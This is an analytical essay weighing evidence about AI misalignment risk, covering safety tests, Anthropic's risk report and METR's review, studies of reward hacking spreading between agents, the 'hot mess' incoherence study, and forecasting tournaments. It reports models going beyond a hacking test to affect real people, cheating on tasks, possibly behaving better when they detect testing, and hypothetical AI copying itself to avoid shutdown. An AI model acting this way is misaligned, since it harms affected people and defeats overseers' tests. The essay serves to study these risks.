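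Better behaviour in a test can have rival explanations. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a test of hacking skills in which AISI gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access, with Anthropic's usual safeguards against hacking switched off. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the test and affected real people and organisations. Newer models behaved better. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether this was because training had improved or because the models could tell they were being tested.

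Suppose a newer model completes 43 runs without going out of bounds. If it were as likely to go out of bounds as Mythos 5 was, the chance of 43 clean runs would be about 1 in 24,000, so the result would be very strong evidence that something had changed. But it would not favour either of the two explanations if both made a clean record equally probable. To tell them apart, testers would have to compare the model's behaviour in tests with its behaviour when it could not know that anyone was watching.

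Gray Swan keeps its scenarios private so that developers cannot train models on them. A model therefore cannot memorise the answers, but it could still recognise that it is being tested. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) states that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control. Companies publish scores on tests of alignment (how well a system's goals match what its developers intend), but Cotra finds it hard to tell whether training has simply taught the models to do well on those tests.

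### Aligned, or not yet able

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) tries to set out the whole case for the safety of the company's own models. It argues that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models is low. Two of its main claims are that the models are unlikely to have strong abilities to act covertly, and that undetected, severe misalignment throughout a model's behaviour is very unlikely. If there were such misalignment, the report considers it only "somewhat likely" that safeguards would prevent a catastrophe.

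METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reviewed this argument in October (*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). METR's best guess was also that the risk was low, but it based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities and gave less weight to the safeguards and to Anthropic's efforts to align the models. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that the methods would detect a higher risk. The review was fairly brief and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or removed parts of it, but made no redactions.

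METR's reason matters more here than its conclusion, because a system that can't cause a catastrophe won't cause one, whatever its motives. Years without a catastrophe therefore can't distinguish aligned systems from misaligned ones that aren't yet able to cause one. If the methods would probably have given the same result for misaligned models, the claim that the models are aligned would not have passed a severe test in Mayo's sense either.

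Limited capabilities also become a weaker reason with each new generation of systems, and developers will need evidence about motives to replace it. METR had relied partly on this reason a year earlier, in its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), which covered the much weaker Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. Once systems can cause a catastrophe, their good behaviour will become evidence that they are aligned. But testing alignment this way is like testing the old bridge by driving 150 tonnes onto it, because a bad result would destroy what the test was meant to protect.

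Barnett and colleagues could answer that outcomes short of catastrophe are also informative, because a weak system with bad motives could still do smaller kinds of harm, and we can see whether it does. They write that people rarely, if ever, catch AIs plotting to kill everyone, although millions of people use them every day in situations that never came up in training. This is some evidence for benign motives, but only if systems with bad motives would reveal them before becoming powerful, and if what we learn from weak systems applies to strong ones.

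### Whether present systems tell us about stronger ones

The second of these is the main auxiliary assumption in the dispute. Yudkowsky and Soares say in their book that it is not a safe assumption. They describe a gap between "before", when an AI is too weak to kill us or to resist changes to its goals, and "after", when it would succeed if it tried. They write, in a passage quoted by Barnett and colleagues, that ideas "can only be tested before the gap" but have to work after it, on the first try. In the supplement they add that what we know about today's models may stop applying if AIs begin to modify themselves or if someone discovers a new kind of algorithm.

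Barnett and colleagues see no reason to expect such a sharp division. Cars, planes and electricity became safer because engineers built one version after another and corrected the faults. Genetically engineering children to be smarter might eventually produce humans who could easily defeat everyone else, but people would have many generations to notice problems before then. They think AI will also pass through a long middle period, in which systems are about as hard to control as a large company such as Microsoft, which would be difficult to shut down but couldn't take over the world.

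Yudkowsky and Soares answer the point about gradual progress with a story about dragons. If you enslave young dragons, how fast they grow up makes little difference, because they will all turn on you together once they are grown. Barnett and colleagues object that nobody knows how dragons behave. Still, the important assumption in the story is that the dragons never attack too early.

That assumption is harder to accept if progress is gradual. Suppose each generation of dangerous systems has a 20 percent chance of trying something serious before it is strong enough to win. With ten such generations, the chance of at least one warning is 89 percent. With two, it is 36 percent. So gradual progress makes a warning more likely, unless systems judge their chances so well that they never act too soon. But a warning helps only if developers respond by changing the system's motives. If they merely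 train it not to show those motives, the next generation will be harder to catch.

The two sides also disagree about how closely training controls a system's motives. Barnett and colleagues reject the comparison with evolution. Natural selection can act only on genes, which contain far less information than a brain and nothing that an animal learns in its lifetime. AI training adjusts every connection in the network directly, so they think it is more like a human upbringing. People who grow up where everyone condemns lending money at interest, for example, usually condemn it too. Their argument is a good reason to expect training to control motives more closely than evolution did, but it doesn't show that the motives will hold in conditions very different from training. People raised with strict rules sometimes abandon them when they gain power.

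A simple calculation shows how much depends on this assumption. Suppose that if a future superintelligence would be safe, present systems are certain to behave well. If it would be dangerous, there is a probability t that present systems would already show signs of it. However many tests present systems pass, their record can favour "safe" over "dangerous" by at most

1 / (1 − t)

If the danger is real but doesn't show in present systems, those systems will pass every test. The strength of a perfect record as evidence against the danger therefore depends on t, the probability that the danger, if real, would show in present systems. Someone who puts t at 0.99 can treat a perfect record as evidence of up to 100 to 1. For someone who puts t at 0.5, the limit is 2 to 1, however many tests the systems pass.

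Barnett and colleagues accuse Yudkowsky and Soares of treating the evidence unevenly, but they do the same. They cite everyday good behaviour and the progress from GPT-1 to GPT-5, but set aside what models do when people try to make them misbehave. Each side could defend its choice by giving a reason to think its preferred evidence carries over better to future systems. That reason would have to be independent of the forecast it supports, as Sober requires of any auxiliary assumption.

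Some independent evidence comes from testing whether present systems behave the same way in different situations. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six leading models. Agents that rarely cheated when they worked alone usually cheated after seeing a teammate do it. Of those that saw a cheat accepted, 94 percent cheated themselves. In networks of 256 agents, 44 percent of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 percent of the others. So models that rarely cheat when tested alone may cheat more often when they work in groups.

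Vaid also found that cheating carried over to new tasks. Agents were moved to a different problem with no record of other agents' work. Of those that had previously seen an accepted cheat, 70 percent cheated, compared with 32 percent of those that had previously seen an empty record. An Anthropic study from August 2026 found that models that learned to cheat during training went on to misbehave in more serious ways, according to the Ukrainian news site InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026). These results support the headline claim of *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026), a news report on the low cheating rates of OpenAI's and Anthropic's newest models.

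In these experiments, bad behaviour spread to new situations more reliably than good behaviour did. That is some reason to take the misbehaviour of present systems more seriously than their good behaviour, though both studies were designed to look for bad behaviour spreading. This pattern also fits the human drives account, since people copy colleagues who get away with cheating. But the experiments only show how behaviour carries over from one present situation to another. Anthropic's risk report lists as one of its limitations that capabilities and tendencies might change suddenly as models grow. Researchers can check for such changes each time they build a larger model, but they can't check how behaviour carries over to a system that could overpower everyone until someone has built one.

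### Wrong goals or a hot mess

The alien, easy and human accounts all treat misbehaviour as evidence of a system's goals. A fourth possibility is that a misbehaving system often isn't pursuing a goal at all. In 2023 the AI researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein proposed that more intelligent systems tend to be less coherent, so an advanced AI would be more of a "hot mess" than a single-minded pursuer of the wrong goal. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, designed a study to distinguish incoherence from pursuit of the wrong goal.

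They gave an AI model the same task many times and divided its error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias measures how far the model's average answer is from the right one. Variance measures how much its answers differ from one attempt to the next. A model that always gives the same wrong answer has only bias, as we would expect if it consistently pursued the wrong goal. The main measure, error-incoherence, is variance divided by total error. It ranges from 0, when every error is consistent, to 1, when none is.

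The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family of models, usually taking at least 30 samples for each question. The tasks included difficult science questions, general knowledge, real programming problems and multiple-choice questions about AI safety. In all of them, the models' errors became more incoherent as they reasoned for longer or took more actions. When the researchers divided the attempts at each question into shorter and longer ones, the longer ones were more incoherent but about as accurate, so the fact that hard questions take longer does not fully explain the result. Sonnet 4 gave a different response nearly every time it was asked about being disconnected.

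Larger Qwen3 models, up to 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), made fewer errors overall. Their remaining errors were more coherent on easy questions and less coherent on the hardest ones, though the trend on the hardest questions was noisy. The researchers also trained small models to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As these models grew, bias fell much faster than variance, meaning that they learned what the goal was sooner than they learned to pursue it steadily.

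Hägele and colleagues conclude that advanced AI is more likely to cause something like industrial accidents than to pursue a wrong goal consistently. Their results favour incoherence over a single fixed goal for these models on these tasks. But Yudkowsky and Soares expect present systems to have a peculiar mix of drives, not a single fixed goal, and such a mix could easily produce different behaviour from one attempt to the next.

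The measure can also be misleading when misbehaviour is rare. Score each run as 1 if the system does some particular harmful thing and 0 if it doesn't, and let p be the proportion of runs in which it does. The target is 0, so the total error is p, the squared bias is p², and the variance is p(1 − p). Error-incoherence is therefore

p(1 − p) / p = 1 − p

A system that does the same harmful thing in one run out of ten has an error-incoherence of 0.9. It counts as mostly incoherent by this measure, even if it pursued the same wrong goal with great skill in every harmful run. The measure captures how predictable the outcome of a task is, not how purposeful the system is within a single attempt.

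Incoherence may also be easier to correct than a wrong goal. When the researchers averaged several of o4-mini's answers to the same question, variance fell in proportion to the number of answers and bias stayed the same. If variance initially makes up 80 percent of the error, averaging 32 answers reduces its share to about 11 percent. The researchers point out that an AI acting in the world often can't average its attempts, because it can't undo its actions and try again. But a more capable system might find other ways to catch its own mistakes. Companies already rely on agents for long tasks. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'*, reports OpenAI's statement that its agents do three days' work for every day's work done by its human researchers. Such reliance is compatible with a rising share of variance, because variance and bias can both shrink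 while bias shrinks faster.

Hägele and colleagues acknowledge the limit that matters most for the dispute between alien, easy and human accounts. Their main tasks had clear right answers, and they believe that training had not rewarded the models for anything else. Where training rewards the wrong thing, as with cheating and flattery, they expect bias to dominate as models improve, because a better model will pursue the wrong target more reliably. A more direct test would apply the same measure to tasks where a model can gain by cheating, and check whether it cheats on the same ones every time. Gemini 3.8 Flash's average cheating rate of 62.8 percent could mean that it cheated in about that share of runs in every scenario, or that it always cheated in about 16 of the 25 scenarios and hardly ever in the others. Gray Swan already runs each variant of a scenario five times, but Hägele and colleagues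 used 30 samples to get stable estimates.

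## Forecasting studies that looked for questions on which the sides differ

Disputes about how present AI systems behave usually begin after the behaviour has been seen, when each side already has an explanation for it. Several researchers instead asked people who disagree about AI catastrophe what they expected over the next few years, then waited to see who was right.

### The persuasion tournament

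The largest attempt was the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. It had 169 participants, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, according to a post Rose Hadshar wrote with the institute. Superforecasters are generalists with an outstanding record of predicting events, usually a year or two ahead. The tournament rewarded persuasive arguments as well as accurate forecasts, but neither group persuaded the other much. The median AI expert gave a 3 percent chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38 percent.

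Participants also made forecasts about the near future. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that both groups underestimated AI progress. The table shows the probability each group gave to four results that AI systems later achieved.

| Result | Superforecasters | Experts | Likelihood ratio for the experts |
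|---|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a set of mathematics problems | 9.3% | 21.4% | 2.3 |
| Score on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% | 3.5 |
| Score on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% | 2.2 |
| Gold-level performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% | 3.7 |

If the four results were independent, together they would favour the experts' forecasts by about 65 to 1. But anyone who underestimated the general pace of AI progress would have been wrong about all four, so together they are much weaker evidence. They also bear only on the pace of progress, which does not distinguish pessimists from optimists.

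Experts in other fields did worse than the superforecasters on some questions. The climate experts' median forecast for the 2024 cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $3.50 a kilogram, and the superforecasters' was $4.50. The actual cost was $7.50. Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate.

### Short-run accuracy and long-run beliefs

The institute had hoped that short-run accuracy would help show whose long-run forecasts to trust, but it found no significant correlation between participants' short-run accuracy and their estimates of long-term risk. This record is therefore no reason to dismiss either the worried or the unworried participants as bad forecasters.

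The result is weaker evidence that skill and beliefs about risk are unrelated. Even with all 169 participants, a correlation smaller than about 0.15 would not be statistically significant at the usual 5 percent level. The questions also covered climate technology, nuclear weapons, bioweapons and AI, and a good forecast of the price of hydrogen is little evidence of good judgement about AI.

The scoring may also have favoured people who expect little to change. Individual superforecasters and experts failed to beat a simple rule that predicted no change, partly because many questions concerned rare events that did not happen. That rule would be useless for deciding whether AI will be an exception to this pattern of little change. The missing correlation means only that this test favoured neither high nor low estimates of the risk, not that the two are equally plausible.

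### A bet on the olympiad

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, and Yudkowsky had already chosen the mathematical olympiad as a test. In November 2021 they debated how AI would develop, including whether its progress would be smooth or sudden, and then looked for a prediction on which they differed. Christiano's *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (2022) describes the one they found. Christiano gave less than an 8 percent chance that an AI would be able to win a gold medal at one of the olympiads from 2022 to 2025, and Yudkowsky gave more than 16 percent.

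Christiano treated his own forecast as exactly 8 percent and Yudkowsky's as exactly 16 percent, and worked out in advance how strongly each result would favour one of them. A gold medal would favour Yudkowsky by 2 to 1, or one bit of evidence. No gold medal would favour Christiano by 0.92 to 0.84, which is about 1.1 to 1, or an eighth of a bit.

In July 2025 OpenAI announced that one of its models had performed at gold-medal level on the International Math Olympiad. In *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad*, Willison quotes OpenAI researcher Alexander Wei, who said the model was tested in two sessions of four and a half hours with no tools or internet. A prediction market on the question later resolved to "yes", and Christiano confirmed the result.

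He had written that a gold medal might raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25 to 40 percent, and his probability of a sudden takeoff from 30 to 50 percent. These are large changes, but they would affect the probability of catastrophe only indirectly. If someone puts the chance of catastrophe at 40 percent with a sudden takeoff and 15 percent without one, the same increase in the probability of a sudden takeoff would raise their overall chance of catastrophe from 22.5 to 27.5 percent. Someone who thought catastrophe equally likely either way would not change their estimate.

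Christiano also warned that the bet mostly tested an intuition about a field he had never worked in. He and Yudkowsky were optimistic about similar methods for proving theorems, so the result would reveal little about their deeper disagreement over intelligence. Other people had thought gold more likely than either of them did. One commenter put the chance at 30 percent, and the result favours that forecast over Yudkowsky's by nearly 2 to 1.

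They failed to find a matching prediction that Yudkowsky thought very unlikely and that would resolve in time. Yudkowsky named some developments that seemed more probable on Christiano's view, such as the world economy doubling within four years before the world ends. Christiano was willing to bet on fast growth, but he pointed out that Yudkowsky could hardly win before the end was near, because an economy that has not doubled yet may still do so later.

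### Eleven people on each side

The Forecasting Research Institute searched more systematically for questions on which the sides differ in April and May 2023. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), describe an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out what would change their minds. They recruited 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 who thought a catastrophe unlikely, nine of whom were superforecasters.

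The question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. That meant either human extinction or a collapse that kept the population below a million, or the world economy below $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years. Over eight weeks, the worried group's median forecast fell from 25 to 20 percent, and the other group's rose from 0.10 to 0.12 percent. The debate was not the main reason for the worried group's fall. Six of its members lowered their forecasts, and three of those six cited how governments and the public had begun to respond to AI risk.

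Misunderstanding does not seem to explain the gap. The median participant spent 31 hours on the project in the worried group and 80 in the less worried group, and each group could summarise the other's arguments well. The institute called the less worried participants "skeptics", but most expected very capable AI. Their median forecast was a 90 percent chance that, by 2100, AI would outperform people at the thinking involved in more than 95 percent of economically relevant fields. The worried group's was 88 percent.

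The groups differed much more about what would follow. The institute asked when AI would have as much power relative to people as people had relative to other species in 2023. The worried group's median answer was 2045, and the other group's was 2450. When the institute asked about a wider range of very bad outcomes over the next thousand years, the worried group's median probability was 40 percent and the other group's was 30 percent. Much of their disagreement was therefore about timing and how complete a disaster would be.

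### How to score a crux

Participants and organisers came up with about 250 possible cruxes, and the institute turned the most promising into forecasting questions, nearly all of which would resolve by 2030. For each question, participants estimated the probability that the event in question (C) would happen, and the probability of an existential catastrophe (U) if it did. The institute then calculated the probability each participant should give U if C did not happen.

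The first score, the value of information, measures how much a person should expect the answer to change their own forecast:

value = P(C) × D(C) + P(not-C) × D(not-C)

Here D(C) measures how far learning C would move the person:

D(C) = P(U|C) × log[P(U|C) / P(U)] + P(not-U|C) × log[P(not-U|C) / P(not-U)]

D(not-C) is the same formula with not-C in place of C. As with the geologists' expected weight of evidence, the score is zero if the answer would change nothing. An event that would be alarming but is very unlikely also scores low.

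In the institute's example, Alice puts the chance of catastrophe at 20 percent. She gives a 35 percent chance that AI will learn to copy itself and avoid shutdown by 2030. Her estimate of catastrophe rises to 28 percent if that happens and falls to 15.7 percent if it does not. With logarithms to base 10, the question scores about 0.0045. This is about 2 percent of the maximum, 0.217, which a question would score if its answer settled for certain whether the catastrophe would happen. The worried group's best questions scored about the same as Alice's.

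The second score, the value of discrimination, measures how much closer two people's estimates should be after they learn the answer to a question. In one pair, the person the study calls Blake put the chance of catastrophe at 0.2 percent and the person it calls Yael put it at 22.9 percent, a gap of 22.7 points. Their best question was whether METR or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading AI models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down outside the laboratory.

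| | Blake | Yael | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability that the answer is yes | 15% | 31.5% | |
| Chance of catastrophe if yes | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 points |
| Chance of catastrophe if no | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 points |

The institute combined their two probabilities of a yes into one, about 22 percent, by taking the geometric mean of the odds. Weighting the two gaps by that figure gives an expected gap of 21.7 points, about one point smaller than before. (Rosenberg and colleagues give 21.48, apparently because they applied a 5.35 percent reduction from their logarithmic score directly to the gap in percentage points.)

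Even this small convergence depends on whose probability of a yes we use. The expected gap is still 22.7 points if we use Yael's, because nobody can expect evidence to move their own estimate in a particular direction. It shrinks to about 20.9 if we use Blake's. We should expect the sides to converge only to the extent that Yael is overestimating the chance of dangerous capabilities. If METR finds them, the gap will widen, because Yael will become much more worried and Blake hardly at all.

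Participants can do much better in principle. In another of the institute's examples, one person puts the chance of catastrophe at 1 percent and another puts it at 40 percent. Both think catastrophe is very likely if AI causes explosive economic growth by 2030 and very unlikely otherwise, but the first gives that growth a 1 percent chance and the second gives it 44 percent. They will almost agree once they know whether the growth has happened. So a good crux needs to be a question whose answer people predict differently but would interpret the same way.

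### The questions that scored best

The table shows the median forecasts for six of the questions. The last column gives the expected change in disagreement for the median pair of opponents, as a percentage on the institute's logarithmic scale.

| Event by 2030 | Worried group | Less worried group | Expected change in disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR or a similar group finds that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown | 25% | 1% | 5.4% less |
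| The computing needed for the best performance in a major field of AI falls a hundredfold within a month | 15% | 2% | 1.4% less |
| Researchers publish four examples of AI models pursuing subgoals that would serve almost any aim | 65% | 14% | none |
| AI solves one of a list of famous open problems in mathematics | 10% | 20% | 1.6% more |
| The US adopts at least four of 12 proposed AI policies | 65% | 15% | 7.1% more |
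| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their estimates of the risk | 20% | 3% | 10.3% more |

The question about METR was the best crux for 49 of the 121 pairs of opponents, counting both versions that the institute asked. Going by the group medians, a yes would favour the worried group's forecasts over the other group's by 25 to 1, while a no would favour the less worried group's by only about 1.3 to 1. METR's October 2026 review of Anthropic's models still relied mainly on the models' limited capabilities, which suggests that the condition for a yes has not yet been met.

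The question about subgoals shows why a difference in predictions is not enough. The worried group thought the event nearly five times as probable as the other group did, so the answer will be some evidence of which group forecasts AI research better. But whatever the answer, the median participant in each group would not change their estimate of catastrophe. One worried participant remarked that such behaviour would not be very difficult to demonstrate.

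The question at the bottom of the table, whether the researchers would halve their estimates, would change only one side's forecast. A worried participant called Riley put the chance of catastrophe at 30 percent, and would lower it to 15 percent if the researchers halved their estimates or raise it to about 34 percent if they did not. Claire, on the other side, thought a catastrophe practically impossible and would not change her forecast either way. She also thought the researchers very unlikely to change their minds, so the combined forecast gives a lower chance of halving than Riley expected, and the expected gap between Riley's and Claire's forecasts of catastrophe grows by about 3 points.

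Each group's most informative question was whether people it already trusted would change their minds. The worried group trusted alignment researchers, and the other group trusted superforecasters. Such a change could reflect new evidence that participants cannot yet describe, but the change alone would not show what that evidence was.

The study was small, and the institute chose the participants because they disagreed. They may also have imagined different events when they answered the same question. A worried person might take "resists shutdown" to mean that an AI defies a government, while someone less worried might picture a technicality. *all forecasting is conditional forecasting* objects more generally that people who disagree often use different concepts, so a shared list of questions can miss the ideas that matter most to each of them. An alternative is to take an opponent's whole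 model, put in your own probabilities and see where the result changes.

### Conditional trees

The institute also tried to improve the questions. McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Conditional Trees*, interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters. Each first estimated the chance that AI would reduce the human population below 5,000 by 2100, then named an event that had at least a 10 percent chance of happening and would substantially change that estimate. Interviewers could then ask what else would matter if that event had happened. This produced a tree in which each later question depended on the answers to earlier ones.

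The researchers turned these events into 75 precise questions, and eight superforecasters rated how informative they were. Among questions resolving by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as popular questions about AI on forecasting websites. But the popular questions were not very informative. The best of them, on whether a project to align superintelligence would succeed, was 0.28 percent as informative as a perfect question, compared with 6.3 percent for the best question from the interviews.

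That question asked whether AI would cause deaths on a large scale and meet an ineffectual response. The next best, at 3.6 percent, asked whether AI systems would seriously restrict the lives of part of a country's population by 2030, for example by keeping at least 5 percent of adults from voting in a national election. These superforecasters would therefore learn most from disasters. The experts were more interested in whether researchers had aligned advanced AI, which people could in principle find out without anyone being harmed.

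Four of the most informative questions have been open to public forecasts on the website Metaculus since August 2024. When questions begin to resolve in 2030, the institute plans to check whether forecasters change their minds as they said they would. People may find it easier to promise to change their minds than to do it, especially if they can argue about what an event meant.

### The Riemann hypothesis

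One question in the adversarial collaboration seems to have an answer already. The question was whether AI would be responsible for solving the Collatz conjecture, a remaining problem on David Hilbert's 1900 list, or a Millennium Prize problem. The Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed, is on both lists, and mathematicians using AI proved it in November 2026. For the proof to count formally, a panel has to agree that AI identified its key pieces.

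The less worried group had given this event a 20 percent chance and the worried group 10 percent, so it favours the less worried group's forecasts by 2 to 1. That is weak evidence, because these were medians of ten-minute forecasts by a few people. It also provides very little evidence about the risk of catastrophe, because the median worried participant had expected to be slightly less worried after such a proof, and the median participant in the other group had expected almost no change.

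MIRI had raised the possibility much earlier, in its 2007 essay *The Power of Intelligence*, which Randall discussed. The proof counts against the view that machines would not do original mathematics for many decades, if ever. If a sceptic had given the proof a 2 percent chance by 2026, and someone who agreed with the essay had given it 20 percent, the result would favour the essay's view by 10 to 1.

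An AI system's proof of a theorem does not count against optimists, who also expected very capable AI. The proof does not help decide whether very capable AI will have goals of its own either, because a system can prove a theorem whether or not it has any goal beyond the proof.

### Two days in search of a disagreement

In July 2025 supporters of two widely read forecasts met at a workshop to look for near-term predictions on which they strongly disagreed. One forecast, *AI 2027* by Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and Thomas Larsen, describes AI taking over AI research and progress then accelerating dramatically. The other, *AI as Normal Technology* by Narayanan and Kapoor, predicts that AI will spread gradually, like electricity or the internet. Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (2025), a joint statement by both sets of authors, reports that after two days they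 had failed to find any such predictions.

Both sides agreed that AI might match or beat human experts on nearly all existing benchmarks by 2027 or 2028, and that it might still be unable to book a flight reliably at the end of 2029. Such forecasts allow a wide range of results, few of which would favour one side. If AI masters the benchmarks, Narayanan and Kapoor can say that benchmarks are a poor guide to real work. If it keeps failing at simple tasks, *AI 2027* can be read as expecting such failures until shortly before the acceleration.

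A shared forecast can also fail without favoring either side. Both sides expected that, in early 2029, AIs would still be unable to "independently discover new science". The Riemann proof is some evidence against that forecast, depending on how much the human mathematicians contributed and whether mathematics counts as science. But even if the forecast was wrong, the likelihood ratio between the two sides may still be close to 1, because both made it.

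Both sides agree that it would count heavily against Narayanan and Kapoor if companies develop and deploy "strong AGI" within the next decade. Both use the term for AI that can do virtually everything people can, just as well but faster and more cheaply. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that their view will then have failed or stopped being useful. The *AI 2027* authors think strong AGI is more likely than not within the decade, and their median dates were 2030, 2033 and 2035.

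Suppose *AI 2027* gives strong AGI a 60 percent chance of arriving within the decade and *AI as Normal Technology* gives it 5 percent. If strong AGI arrived in that time, the result would favour *AI 2027* by 12 to 1. If it didn't, the result would favour *AI as Normal Technology* by about 2.4 to 1. Either result would be useful evidence about the pace of AI, but not about whether strong AGI is safe.

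The statement contains no agreed test that would give an earlier answer. The people who wrote it said that such measures would be an important contribution and that they were working on them together. In May 2026 Narayanan, Kapoor and 15 others introduced CRUX, a project that evaluates AI on open-ended tasks in the real world. Princeton's *Arvind Narayanan introduces CRUX, a platform to evaluate frontier AI capabilities* (2026) lists no one who wrote *AI 2027* among the authors. CRUX's results may still help to decide between the two forecasts if both sides state in advance what they expect the next system to manage.
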